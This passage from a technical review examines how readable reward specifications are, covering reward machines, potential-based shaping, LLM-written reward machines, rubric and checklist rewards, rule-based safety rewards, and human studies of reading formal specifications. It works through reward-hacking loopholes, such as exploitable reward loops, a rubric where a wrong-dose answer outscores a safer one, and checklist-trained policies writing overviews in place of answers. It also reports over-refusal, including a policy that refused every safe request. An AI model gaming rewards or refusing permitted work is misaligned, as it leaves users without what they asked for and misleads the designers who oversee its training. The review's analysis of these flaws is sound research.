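where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor. With a reward machine, the potential can depend on the stage alone.

In the key-and-door machine, we can give "has key" and "door open" a potential of 1 and the other stages 0, and replace the 1 for the key with the extra reward from these potentials. Picking up the key then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Dropping it earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is worth −0.9 at the time of the pickup because it comes one step later. One round of the loop is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, even with the "dropped key" transition in place. Finishing is worth 2 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.18, the same as the goal by itself.

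This works for any potential. Over a whole run, the sum adds each situation's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, and the discounting makes the two cancel. Only the starting situation's potential is left, because final stages have a potential of 0. Every run from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. They trace several well-known bugs in shaped rewards to bonuses that did not have this form.

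*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the guarantee comes from the potentials, and that a reward machine by itself is only a way of representing a reward. The key-and-door machine with the "dropped key" transition is a valid reward machine but lacks the guarantee, and its best policy never finishes the task.

Toro Icarte and colleagues have a program that chooses the potentials. It treats the machine as a small task in its own right and works out how much reward is still available from each stage. For the coffee machine with a discount factor of 0.9, that is 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 afterwards. They then use these values with a minus sign as potentials. Parac, Ardon and colleagues use a plus sign in their own shaping term. The table applies both choices to the coffee machine:

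| What the agent does | Reward on the diagram | Shaped, minus sign | Shaped, plus sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| waits without coffee | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| gets coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| waits with coffee | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| delivers coffee | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| breaks a decoration, without coffee | 0 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
| breaks a decoration, with coffee | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

All three columns have the same best policy, but someone who saw only the third might think the designer wanted broken decorations, and someone who saw only the fourth might think delivering coffee didn't matter. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) likewise objects that the intermediate rewards from automatic shaping "do not carry any interpretable meaning", and proposes rewards based on measured quantities such as the distance to the next target.

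Shaping therefore fits poorly with the third premise, that designers read what training optimises, because training uses different numbers from those on the diagram. A designer who knows the theorem can ignore the difference when working out which policy is best, but not when predicting what a half-trained agent will do, since shaping changes what the agent learns first. Shaping may also fail to help learning, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, where it helped most methods on grids but not in environments with continuous positions and speeds.

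*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages the potential over the possible stages when unreliable detectors leave the stage uncertain.

### Machines written by a language model

Writing stages, rewards and detectors by hand takes an expert. In *ARM-FM*, Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) gave the job to a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, using OpenAI's GPT-4o for most tasks. They described the environment and the task to the model and asked it for a compact reward machine in a fixed plain-text format. They then prompted a model to act as critic and look for missing cases, unintended loops and rewards the agent could exploit. Drafting and criticism alternated for several rounds, and a person could take the critic's place. The model then wrote a short Python function to detect each named condition. The function for "has key"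 checks whether the agent is carrying an object of the type "key".

The model also writes a short instruction for each stage, such as "pick up a blue key". Another program converts the instruction into a list of numbers, which the agent receives along with its observations of the environment. Similar instructions give similar numbers, so what the agent learns in one task carries over to others. In one demonstration, an agent trained on two tasks completed a third that combined familiar steps, without further training.

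GPT-4o's machine for DoorKey has the same stages as the one above. It rewards the key with 0.2, the open door with 0.3 and the goal with 1, and penalizes the "dropped key" transition by 0.2. Castanyer and colleagues point out that this penalty exactly cancels the reward for the key, though with discounting it counts slightly less because it comes later. At their discount factor of 0.99, dropping and retaking the key forever is worth about 0.10, while picking it up once and keeping it is worth 0.20, so the agent has no reason to drop it.

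Agents trained with reward machines did better on DoorKey grids of several sizes than agents with the standard reward, agents with an added curiosity bonus, and a language model that chose the actions itself. On three harder grid tasks, the agent with a reward machine reached near-perfect reward and the others made no progress. In one of these tasks, the key to the second door is behind another locked door. In Craftium, a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, the agent had to find wood, stone and iron before it could mine a diamond. The agent with a reward machine consistently completed this sequence, while the same algorithm without one barely started it.

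The results on Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, were more mixed. Agents with the reward machine had higher success rates on most tasks than agents rewarded only for success, but one task, placing an object on a shelf, needed careful tuning. Castanyer and colleagues removed the benchmark's own detailed reward for this comparison, so the experiment does not show whether the reward machine matches a reward that an expert has tuned by hand.

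The quality of the reward machine depends on the language model that writes it. Castanyer and colleagues had open models of different sizes write machines, detectors and instructions for 1,000 small grid tasks. Larger models got all three right much more often. Some models were better at one part than another. Mistral-Small, for example, was better at writing valid machines than correct detectors. Another language model graded the results, though, so the scores depend on its judgement.

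Parac, Ardon and colleagues used a stricter test. They compared generated machines with ones experts had written for the same tasks, and counted a success only if both gave the same rewards for every possible sequence of events. The language model Gemma 4 31B passed in 114 of 120 attempts, and the six failures were malformed machines. When given the experts' list of named conditions, it passed all 120. This is good evidence that a model can translate a clear description of a short task into a correct machine. However, the researchers trained their policies on the experts' machines, so their training results don't test the generated ones.

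### Reading the generated machines

Castanyer and colleagues describe the generated machines as "both interpretable and easily modifiable", based on their own experience with them. They did not test whether other people could understand the machines. The human corrections they report give the claim some support. In one task, the first machine had no transition for dropping a key, and a person asked the model to add one. In another, the rewards were too sparse, and a person suggested rewarding the agent for entering new rooms. On Meta-World, the robot arm learned to grasp the object without moving it, and a person rescaled the rewards. The first two corrections needed only a sentence or so of advice, which nobody could give to a learned reward model in the same way.

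They also argue that their machines preserve the best policy of the original task. Their proof sketch requires that no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward and that the final reward is larger than everything an agent can earn without finishing. These conditions rule out endless loops but not detours. Suppose one route reaches a goal worth 1 in four steps, and another takes six but passes a subgoal worth 0.5 after three. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth 0.66. The long one is worth 0.53 without the subgoal reward and 0.90 with it. Zhai and colleagues prove more generally that when several routes lead to the goal, rewards for one-time subgoals greatly reduce the computation needed to find a successful policy, but the policy may not take the shortest path.

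The Meta-World machine in Castanyer and colleagues' appendix violates the condition on cycles, although they write that all the machines in their experiments meet it. The machine gives the arm 0.20 for coming near the object and 0.40 for grasping it. If the arm loses its grip, the machine deducts 0.40 and returns to the first stage. The arm keeps the 0.20 for coming near, and since it is still next to the object, it can collect that reward again straight away. Each round of gripping and letting go therefore earns a net 0.20. Fifteen rounds earn 3.0 before discounting, more than the 2.9 earned by going through every stage once and completing the task. Deducting 0.60 instead, or returning to the "near the object" stage, would fix this.

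The Craftium machine in the appendix has a different error. It attaches the rewards for stone, iron and diamond to the first stage, where only getting wood moves the machine forward. Taken literally, it would give a reward of 0.25 for wood and no other reward. The trained agent did learn the full sequence, so the program probably used another version or applied the list less strictly. Either way, someone reading the published machine would be wrong about what the agent was rewarded for.

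Castanyer and colleagues report no robot that exploited the Meta-World loop, possibly because the task is so hard that training never found it. Still, the flaw remained in a machine with only five stages, even though the critic's instructions explicitly mentioned unintended loops and a person had already adjusted the rewards. The flaw is easy to see after adding up the rewards around each cycle. Standard graph algorithms can find every cycle with a positive total, and Castanyer and colleagues suggest automated checks of this kind as future work.

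## How rubrics and written rules turn subgoals into reward for language models

A rubric scheme usually has a verifier in place of a reward machine's labelling function. The verifier is a language model that outputs yes or no for each criterion. The rest of the calculation is simpler than in a reward machine because it has no stages and keeps no record of what came before.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes two uses for rubric rewards. Rubric rewards make reinforcement learning possible for questions that have no single correct answer. They can also supplement a check of the final answer, for example by penalising spurious steps in a mathematical argument that still reaches the right number.

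### From a prompt to a reward

For each prompt, Gunjal and colleagues' program takes 16 answers from the policy, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, checks every answer against every criterion. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the verifier answers yes and 0 if it answers no. Dividing by the total weight makes scores from long and short rubrics comparable. With a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", the formula becomes the ordinary pass-or-fail reward for mathematics. The verifier can also be a program. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, checks all but one of its criteria with code.

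Negative criteria need more care. Suppose a patient asks which drug to take for an infection, and the rubric is:

| The answer … | Weight |
|---|---|
| names the right drug | 5 |
| explains when to take it | 3 |
| mentions the main side effects | 2 |
| states a wrong dose | −2 |

Gunjal and colleagues reword negative criteria as positive ones before scoring. "States a wrong dose", with a weight of −2, becomes "avoids stating a wrong dose", with a weight of 2, so the weights add up to 12. An answer that only names the right drug gets (5 + 2)/12, or 0.58, because it also avoids stating a wrong dose. An answer that meets all three of the original positive criteria but states a wrong dose gets (5 + 3 + 2)/12, or 0.83.

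A reader can find this problem without training anything. The wrong dose loses 2 points, while the explanation and the side effects together earn 5, so the dangerous answer scores higher unless the penalty is larger than 5. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics allow penalties of only −1 or −2. In training, they used the category weights described earlier (1.0, 0.7 and 0.3), plus 0.9 for negative criteria, which they call pitfalls. With those weights, the answer with the wrong dose still scores higher, 0.69 to 0.66.

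Other researchers count errors differently. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a convention that subtracts penalties, divides by the positive weights only, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. *V-Rubrics* (2026) treats an error as a veto that cancels the credit for everything else. The table compares these with a rule that gives a reward only if the answer meets every criterion and avoids the error:

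| Answer | Error reversed | Error subtracted | Error as veto | All must hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right drug only | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| all three, wrong dose | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| all three, no error | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blank | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in the first two columns usually train the policy in the same way. Gunjal and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward from each reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. This cancels any constant added to every reward and any positive number multiplying them all, which are the only differences between the two columns.

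Clipping creates an exception when an answer contains only a wrong dose. The answer would score −0.2 in the second column, but clipping raises this to 0, the same as a blank answer. A policy that can't give any correct information about the drug would therefore not be penalized for guessing a dose.

A reader also has to know what "yes" means on each line. The pitfall in Gunjal and colleagues' published medical rubric describes a fault (the answer "does not mention the risks" of correcting too quickly), whereas the one in their chemistry rubric describes good behaviour (the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about solubility). Both have a weight of −1, so the chemistry rubric, taken literally, would penalise an answer for avoiding the mistake. Gunjal and colleagues write that they phrased all pitfalls positively for training, so the problem may affect only the published examples.

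### Other ways to combine the verdicts

Requiring every criterion to hold would stop the policy from making up for a wrong dose by listing side effects. It would also make rewards rare, which is the same problem the standard DoorKey reward has. If each of seven criteria were met by half of the answers, independently of the others, only one answer in 128 would be rewarded. About 88 per cent of groups of 16 answers would then contain no rewarded answer and give GRPO no training signal.

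Several schemes therefore combine the two approaches. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a weighted sum but sets the reward to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests groups of criteria that must all hold. In the drug example, a designer could group "names the right drug" with "avoids stating a wrong dose" and give the pair a weight of 7. The short answer would still get 7/12, but the answer with the wrong dose would fall to 5/12, so the safer answer would now score higher. The designer could still calculate both scores by hand.

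A weighted sum also doesn't account for how criteria depend on one another. An answer can earn points for explaining when to take a drug even if it names the wrong drug. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies for each rubric and calculates an expected reward from it. This reward could match the designer's intentions better, but it is much harder to calculate by hand.

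Even with a plain sum, the written weights can mislead if the verifier gives graded scores instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that criteria with equal weights can then have unequal effects. Suppose two criteria each have a weight of 5. Meeting the first raises the verifier's score from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 4 points, but meeting the second raises it only from 0.4 to 0.6, which adds 1. Rounding every score to yes or no restores the written weights but produces many ties.

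Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge give a single overall grade, without any arithmetic. The rubric uses labels such as "essential" instead of numbers, and the judge is instructed to "consider all rubrics holistically". It might fail a response for giving the wrong dose, or it might barely lower the grade. A good judge could well do better than a fixed penalty of 2, but no reader can work out its rating in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also uses a single call to a judge, but asks for a separate yes or no on every criterion and then computes the weighted sum, so designers can keep the arithmetic without making more calls.

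### Results from rubrics and checklists

Gunjal and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICLR 2026, trained on about 20,000 science prompts as well as the medical set, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. They tested the medical policies on HealthBench, which contains clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, which contains difficult multiple-choice questions. Compared with training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating, their best rubric method achieved relative improvements of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench and 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond.

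GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing on HealthBench, so part of that gain may come from learning what this judge scores highly. This is less of a problem for the GPQA-Diamond result, because the questions have fixed answers.

A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of a reference answer. Policies trained with a rubric outscored those trained on a plain rating, by 32.0 to 23.9 per cent without a reference answer and by 35.9 to 31.7 per cent with one. But all the rubric policies in this comparison learned from the judge's overall grade, so the result supports giving a judge written criteria more than it supports the explicit sum.

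The weights made little difference in another experiment. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Using only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. The weights may therefore be the part of the rubric that matters least, at least on this benchmark.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same four general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and free of factual errors. A designer could read them all in a minute, but they did worse than rubrics written for each prompt because they missed what particular questions required. A designer couldn't read all of the prompt-specific rubrics, because there are too many.

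None of these experiments used a learned reward model as a baseline, but *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) does. The researchers had a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write checklists for 130,000 user instructions and rate each item's importance from 0 to 100. The same model graded answers on each item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the grades. When code could check an item exactly, such as whether a text contains the letter R at least three times, they averaged the code's result with the model's grade.

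For each prompt, the program scored two answers and marked the higher one as chosen and the other as rejected. It kept only the 40 per cent of pairs that differed most on some item. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trained the policy to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones, so the policy never received the weighted score itself. In the drug example, the answer with the wrong dose would become the chosen one, and the size of its lead would no longer affect the training.

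The table shows scores in per cent for the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training on four sources of feedback. Skywork and ArmoRM are learned reward models.

| Benchmark | Before | Checklist | Same judge, no checklist | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77.3 | 78.6 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 84.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 |
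| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 36.2 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 37.6 |

Checklists were the only source of feedback that improved every score. They did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows explicit constraints. This is not very surprising, since a checklist mostly restates the instruction. Skywork did better on the two tests of general conversation, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too strong. The comparison with the same judge is cleaner because only the checklist differs, and the checklist gave better scores on all five benchmarks.

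The reward models were nevertheless better at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of this ability, Skywork was right 98.1 per cent of the time and the checklist score 88.5 per cent. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites this contrast as evidence that breaking a reward into parts helps training. Accuracy on such a test is evidently a poor predictor of which reward trains the better policy.

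In early runs of the checklist study, some policies wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, a sign of reward hacking. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly. To fix the same problem in a learned reward model, they would probably have needed new comparisons.

### Rule-based rewards at OpenAI

OpenAI used written criteria for safety training before the current wave of rubric research. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) starts from short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then rank combinations of these statements. When the model should refuse a request, a brief, polite refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is worse, and an answer with the forbidden content is unacceptable.

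A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward is

R = R_learned + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_learned is the score from an ordinary learned reward model, each φᵢ is one of about 20 numbers based on those probabilities, and wᵢ is its weight. People write the rankings, but a program fits the weights. For every pair in which answer a should rank above answer b, it tries to minimise

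max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a)),

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. The fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop.

Designers can read the rules and see which answers should rank higher, but the weights depend on the learned model whose scores they correct. If that model scores judgmental refusals highly, the fitted penalty for them has to be larger. The third premise, that designers read what training optimises, therefore holds only for the ranking and only if the fit succeeds. Mu and colleagues tested the fit on held-out answers and found far fewer ranking mistakes than with the learned model alone.

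In a human evaluation, the policy trained with rules avoided unsafe content 97.3 per cent of the time and needless refusals 97.0 per cent of the time. A policy trained on human safety comparisons scored 100 and 84.7 per cent on the same measures. When the two measures were combined into a single score, the policy trained with rules got 97.1 and the one trained on human comparisons got 91.7. A policy trained without safety data got 95.8, so the rules made the policy safer but improved the combined score only slightly.

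The human annotators had detailed written instructions, but the first policy trained on their comparisons refused every safe request in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to a shortage of examples in which a needless refusal got a low rating. The failure matters for legibility because the instructions were clear, but the reward model was trained only on the comparisons, which left out part of what the instructions required.

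### Principles broken into questions

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, dropped the learned reward model and gave the questions more structure. They had language models turn three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions, grouped into 40 dimensions. Forty-two of the questions are yes-or-no gates, and the judge grades the others from A to F. The same questions apply to every prompt, except those the judge finds irrelevant, so a person could read the whole list.

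The reward for an answer comes from three steps:

1. If the answer fails a gate, the whole dimension gets −1. Otherwise the dimension gets its lowest grade, with A worth 1, B 0.5, C 0.1, D −0.5 and F −1.
2. Each principle gets the average of its dimensions.
3. The reward is the harmlessness score or the average of the three principles, whichever is lower.

Within a dimension, a good grade can't make up for a bad one. An answer graded A, A and C scores 0.1 for that dimension. The harmlessness score also caps the overall reward, so an answer with 0.9 for helpfulness, 0.9 for honesty and −0.3 for harmlessness gets −0.3, even though its average is 0.5.

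Dineen and colleagues write that a single safety violation caps the reward in this way, but the second step weakens the cap. Suppose an answer fails a gate in one of ten applicable harmlessness dimensions and is perfect in the other nine. Its harmlessness score is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. If it is also perfectly helpful and honest, its reward is 0.8, despite a violation that the designers meant to be decisive. Taking the minimum across the harmlessness dimensions would fix this.

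The policy also writes a draft, criticises it and then writes a revision. If the draft scores R₁ and the revision scores more, R₂, the final reward is

R₁ + R₂ + 10(R₂ − R₁) = 11R₂ − 9R₁.

A perfect draft with a perfect revision earns 2, while the worst possible draft with a perfect revision earns 20. If the revision is no better than the draft, the reward is 2R₂, so the draft's score drops out. A better draft never raises the reward and often lowers it. Dineen and colleagues found harmful content in drafts after training and expected longer training to reduce it. Drafts might still improve as a side effect of better revisions. Anyone can verify the incentive for bad drafts from the published formula, which is an advantage over a learned reward model, but the researchers apparently overlooked this incentive.

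After 100 training steps on harmful prompts, attacks on the QA-LIGN policy succeeded 18.7 per cent of the time across six safety benchmarks. Attacks on a policy trained with DPO succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time after 100 steps and 18.4 per cent after 800. The QA-LIGN policy also refused fewer harmless requests. However, the DPO policies learned from different answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

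The questions also take a lot of computation. By Dineen and colleagues' formula, a single training step with 16 prompts, 5 answers per prompt and 167 questions per answer requires 13,360 calls to the judge.

### Rewards and labels checked by a solver

In all these schemes, a language model's judgment decides most of the individual questions. For logic puzzles, a program can decide more of them. In *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a policy to write each reasoning step in English and as a formula. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then classifies the step.

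Suppose a doctor, a baker and a teacher live in three houses, one in each. The baker lives in house 2, and the doctor doesn't live in house 1. "The doctor lives in house 3" follows from the clues and adds something new, so it earns reward. Repeating it later earns no credit for novelty. "The doctor lives in house 2" contradicts the clues, so it is penalized. Names such as "novel" and "contradictory" have exact definitions here, and the solver applies them without error.

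However, the policy also translates the clues into formulas. If it wrongly writes that the doctor doesn't live in house 3, the solver checks every later step against that wrong clue. The program tests whether the translated puzzle has exactly one answer, which catches some mistakes. It misses this one because the puzzle still has exactly one answer, with the doctor in house 1. On ZebraLogic, a set of such puzzles, the method solved up to 15.4 percentage points more of the puzzles than the best method that rewarded only final answers.

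Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, use a solver for a different purpose, to check the rules that produce training labels. A language model first fills in ten attributes of a request and an answer, including the topic, whether the request asks for explicit steps, and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turn the attributes into a verdict, and a fixed ranking of verdicts decides which of two answers is better. From best to worst, the verdicts are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance.

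The program stores every step. In the first pair of the dataset, a user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertisements by lawyers. The record is, in part:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | benign | benign |
| Refusal | no | yes |
| Substantive information | yes | no |
| Rule applied | benign topic, useful answer | benign topic, refusal |
| Verdict | helpful compliance | unjustified refusal |
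| Rank | 4 | 1 |

An auditor who disagrees with the preference for A can see whether it came from an attribute, a rule or the ranking. The auditor can also recompute the label without calling the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani reproduced all 465 of their training labels this way. The solver showed that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same case. Of the 5,120 combinations of attributes, 476 match no rule, so the program gives no verdict on them.

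The auditor has to trust the attributes, and a single wrong one can reverse a label. Suppose a student asks, for a class, why some chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the attributes are correct, a useful answer is labelled helpful compliance and a refusal is labelled unjustified. If the model wrongly records that the student asked for explicit steps, the useful answer is labelled harmful compliance and the refusal is labelled justified. Training would then favour the refusal, and the record would look just as orderly as it would with correct attributes.

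This kind of mistake is common. Lyu and Rahmani compared the attributes of 200 requests with the majority view of six people. The model agreed with the majority on whether a request asks for explicit steps in 139 of 182 usable cases. In all 43 errors, it labelled a request as asking for steps when the majority did not. Using attributes from two other language models reversed 46 and 40 of the 465 labels, respectively. Nobody has checked the attributes of the answers against human judgement.

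The solver doesn't check whether the rules are sensible either. The rules count any useful answer to a how-to question on a sensitive topic as harmful compliance, and medicines fall under the sensitive topic of chemistry and biology. A correct answer to "How do I safely dispose of leftover painkillers?" would therefore rank below a refusal, even if every attribute were identified correctly. A reader can find this problem in the table of rules, just as they can find the wrong dose in the drug rubric.

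Training a model on the labels lowered its refusal rate from 45.2 to 40.8 per cent on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and from 86.1 to 85.0 per cent on toxic requests. The stored records show why each training pair has its label, but not how the model came to refuse a particular request. Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether auditors find more mistakes with the records than without them.

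## Whether people understand the reward specifications they read

Researchers who call formal specifications interpretable rarely check whether anyone else can interpret them. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) searched the literature from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. Three cited social science in support, but none of the 25 reported an experiment in which people other than the authors tried to interpret the specifications.

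The premise that designers understand what they read therefore rested mostly on the impressions of people who had written specifications themselves. Siu and colleagues tested this premise in an experiment, and several other groups have studied how people read and write formulas and rewards.

### Judging plans for capture the flag

Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment saw a small grid with a blue team, a flag and, in some cases, red opponents that never moved. To win, blue had to bring the flag home while avoiding the opponents. Next to the grid, participants saw a specification in signal temporal logic, the version of temporal logic with time limits and measured quantities. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could call the specification valid, invalid because no plan could satisfy it, or invalid because some plan could satisfy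 it and still lose.

For example, a specification could require blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and always stay at least two squares away from the opponents. Many winning plans satisfy this specification, but it doesn't require blue to bring the flag home. The correct answer is "invalid" because a plan in which blue stops at the flag also satisfies it.

Sixty-two adults took part, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses logic to specify and check systems. After practising with feedback, each person judged 30 specifications and received a small payment for every correct answer. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time (standard deviation 20 percentage points). Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33 per cent, but half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per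 cent.

Most of the mistakes were approvals of specifications that allowed blue to lose. Participants misjudged more than half of these, though they judged more than half of the valid specifications correctly. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A designer can make the same mistake by approving a reward after checking only that the agent earns a good reward when it does the task properly, a check that the reward with the key-dropping loop would pass.

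Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Participants were only about a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher than the others, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong, so a team can't treat an expert reviewer's confidence as evidence that a specification is safe.

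Siu and colleagues also compared three formats: the raw formula, an indented English translation, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't fully explain their mistakes. Rubrics are also in English and rarely involve conditions about time, which probably makes each line easier to read. But anyone approving a rubric still has to consider every kind of answer that could score well, and this experiment suggests that people are bad at that kind of search.

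The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect on accuracy either, although accuracy fell slightly as they grew. The longest formula had 49 symbols, which is short for a real robot's specification.

The task was demanding because participants had to understand the formula and then work out which plans it allowed. They could answer wrongly by misreading the formula or by failing to think of a losing plan. The low score therefore counts against both the first premise and the fourth, that reading a reward lets designers foresee what training produces, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from reading the formula.

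### Misreading "until" and leaving out "always"

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, tested the reading more directly. Two of them had attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker's short introduction to linear temporal logic contained a mistake. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it. The group then tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the logic before. The table shows how many of their translations were wrong:

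| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| English into formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Participants were much better at reading formulas than at writing them. That is somewhat encouraging for designers who review specifications written by a language model. But the formulas were short, and even the researchers misread about one in seven.

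Many errors involved "until". Greenman and colleagues used a panel of coloured lights for most of their questions. "Red until green" requires green to come on at some point, but some participants thought it might never come on. Others thought red had to go off when green came on. The table compares these readings:

| What the lights do | Correct reading | Green may never come on | Red must go off |
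|---|---|---|---|
| red for two steps, then only green | true | true | true |
| only red, forever | false | true | false |
| red for two steps, then both, forever | true | true | false |

About half of the 2021 students, most of the 2022 students, and two of the researchers made the mistake in the third column.

This mistake would matter in the key-and-door task. Suppose a designer writes "(not D) until K" to stop the agent from opening the door without the key. In some grids, the goal is on the agent's side of the door, and the designer expects the agent to walk straight to it. But the formula also requires the agent to get the key, so an agent rewarded for reaching the goal and satisfying the formula will first fetch a key it doesn't need. The designer would probably suspect a problem with training, because the formula still looks right.

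When participants wrote formulas, their most common error was leaving out "always". Without it, Camacho and colleagues' rule about staying in the shed at night becomes "if it is night, the agent is in the shed", which applies only to the first step. If the run starts in daylight, the formula is true whatever happens later, and an agent that spends every night outside still gets the full reward.

Participants also judged whether sequences of lights satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed these answers and found that people had more trouble with sequences that violated the formula than with those that satisfied it. This resembles the bias towards approval in their own experiment, even though these participants had studied the logic and had only one sequence to check at a time.

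### Simple rewards in simple tasks

People do much better when a task is small and they can see the possible behaviours. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked 15 people without AI expertise to predict what a robot would do when moving a suitcase, stacking blocks or driving a passenger. For each task, participants saw either a goal (a list of facts that should be true at the end) or a reward (a table of points, such as 50 for ending the task while holding the suitcase). They then chose the matching behaviour from three videos, and were right 93 per cent of the time with goals and 91 per cent with rewards.

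This is the best evidence for the first premise, and it comes from people with little or no training. But the tasks had only six or seven facts each, actions always had the same effects, and the robot couldn't get stuck in a loop. The videos also made the task easier, because someone who sees three behaviours only has to decide which fits best, while a designer has to think of the behaviours. Siu and colleagues' participants had to do this, and they did far worse.

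Rani and colleagues gave another 15 people the reverse task of watching a video and writing a goal or a reward that would produce the behaviour. Only 18 per cent of the goals were correct, compared with 47 per cent of the rewards. The most common mistake with goals was to include a subgoal, although the format allowed only final conditions. If the robot picked up the suitcase and later put it down, participants often listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a fact to achieve. A reward could include this intermediate step more naturally.

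When the researchers changed the videos to highlight facts that became false, the scores rose to 73 per cent for goals and 67 per cent for rewards, though only five people tried that version. Participants in the main study strongly preferred goals. They took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 seconds to write a reward, and most found goals easier, even though their goals were wrong more often than their rewards. Rani and colleagues suggest testing reward machines in the same way, because these represent intermediate steps explicitly.

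### Adding up rewards over a whole run

Rewards are harder to understand when an agent can collect them repeatedly. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a game where an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The aim is for the agent to be hungry for as few of the 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at every step.

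The researchers asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for this game by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Giving 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked. Nearly all of them wrote something more elaborate, and 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some layouts of the grid. Most of these rewards worked when the food and water were close together but failed when they were far apart.

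One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and quenching thirst mattered more than eating. The resulting reward was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

As a ranking of situations, the table is perfectly reasonable. But under this reward, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way. It earns about 9 × 0.3 on the walk. It then eats for ten steps, the average time before thirst returns, and earns 10 × 1. The walk back, hungry and thirsty, costs about 9. The trip is worth roughly

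2.7 + 10 − 9 = 3.7.

If the agent spends the same 28 steps drinking and stays hungry but not thirsty, it earns 28 × 0.3, or 8.4.

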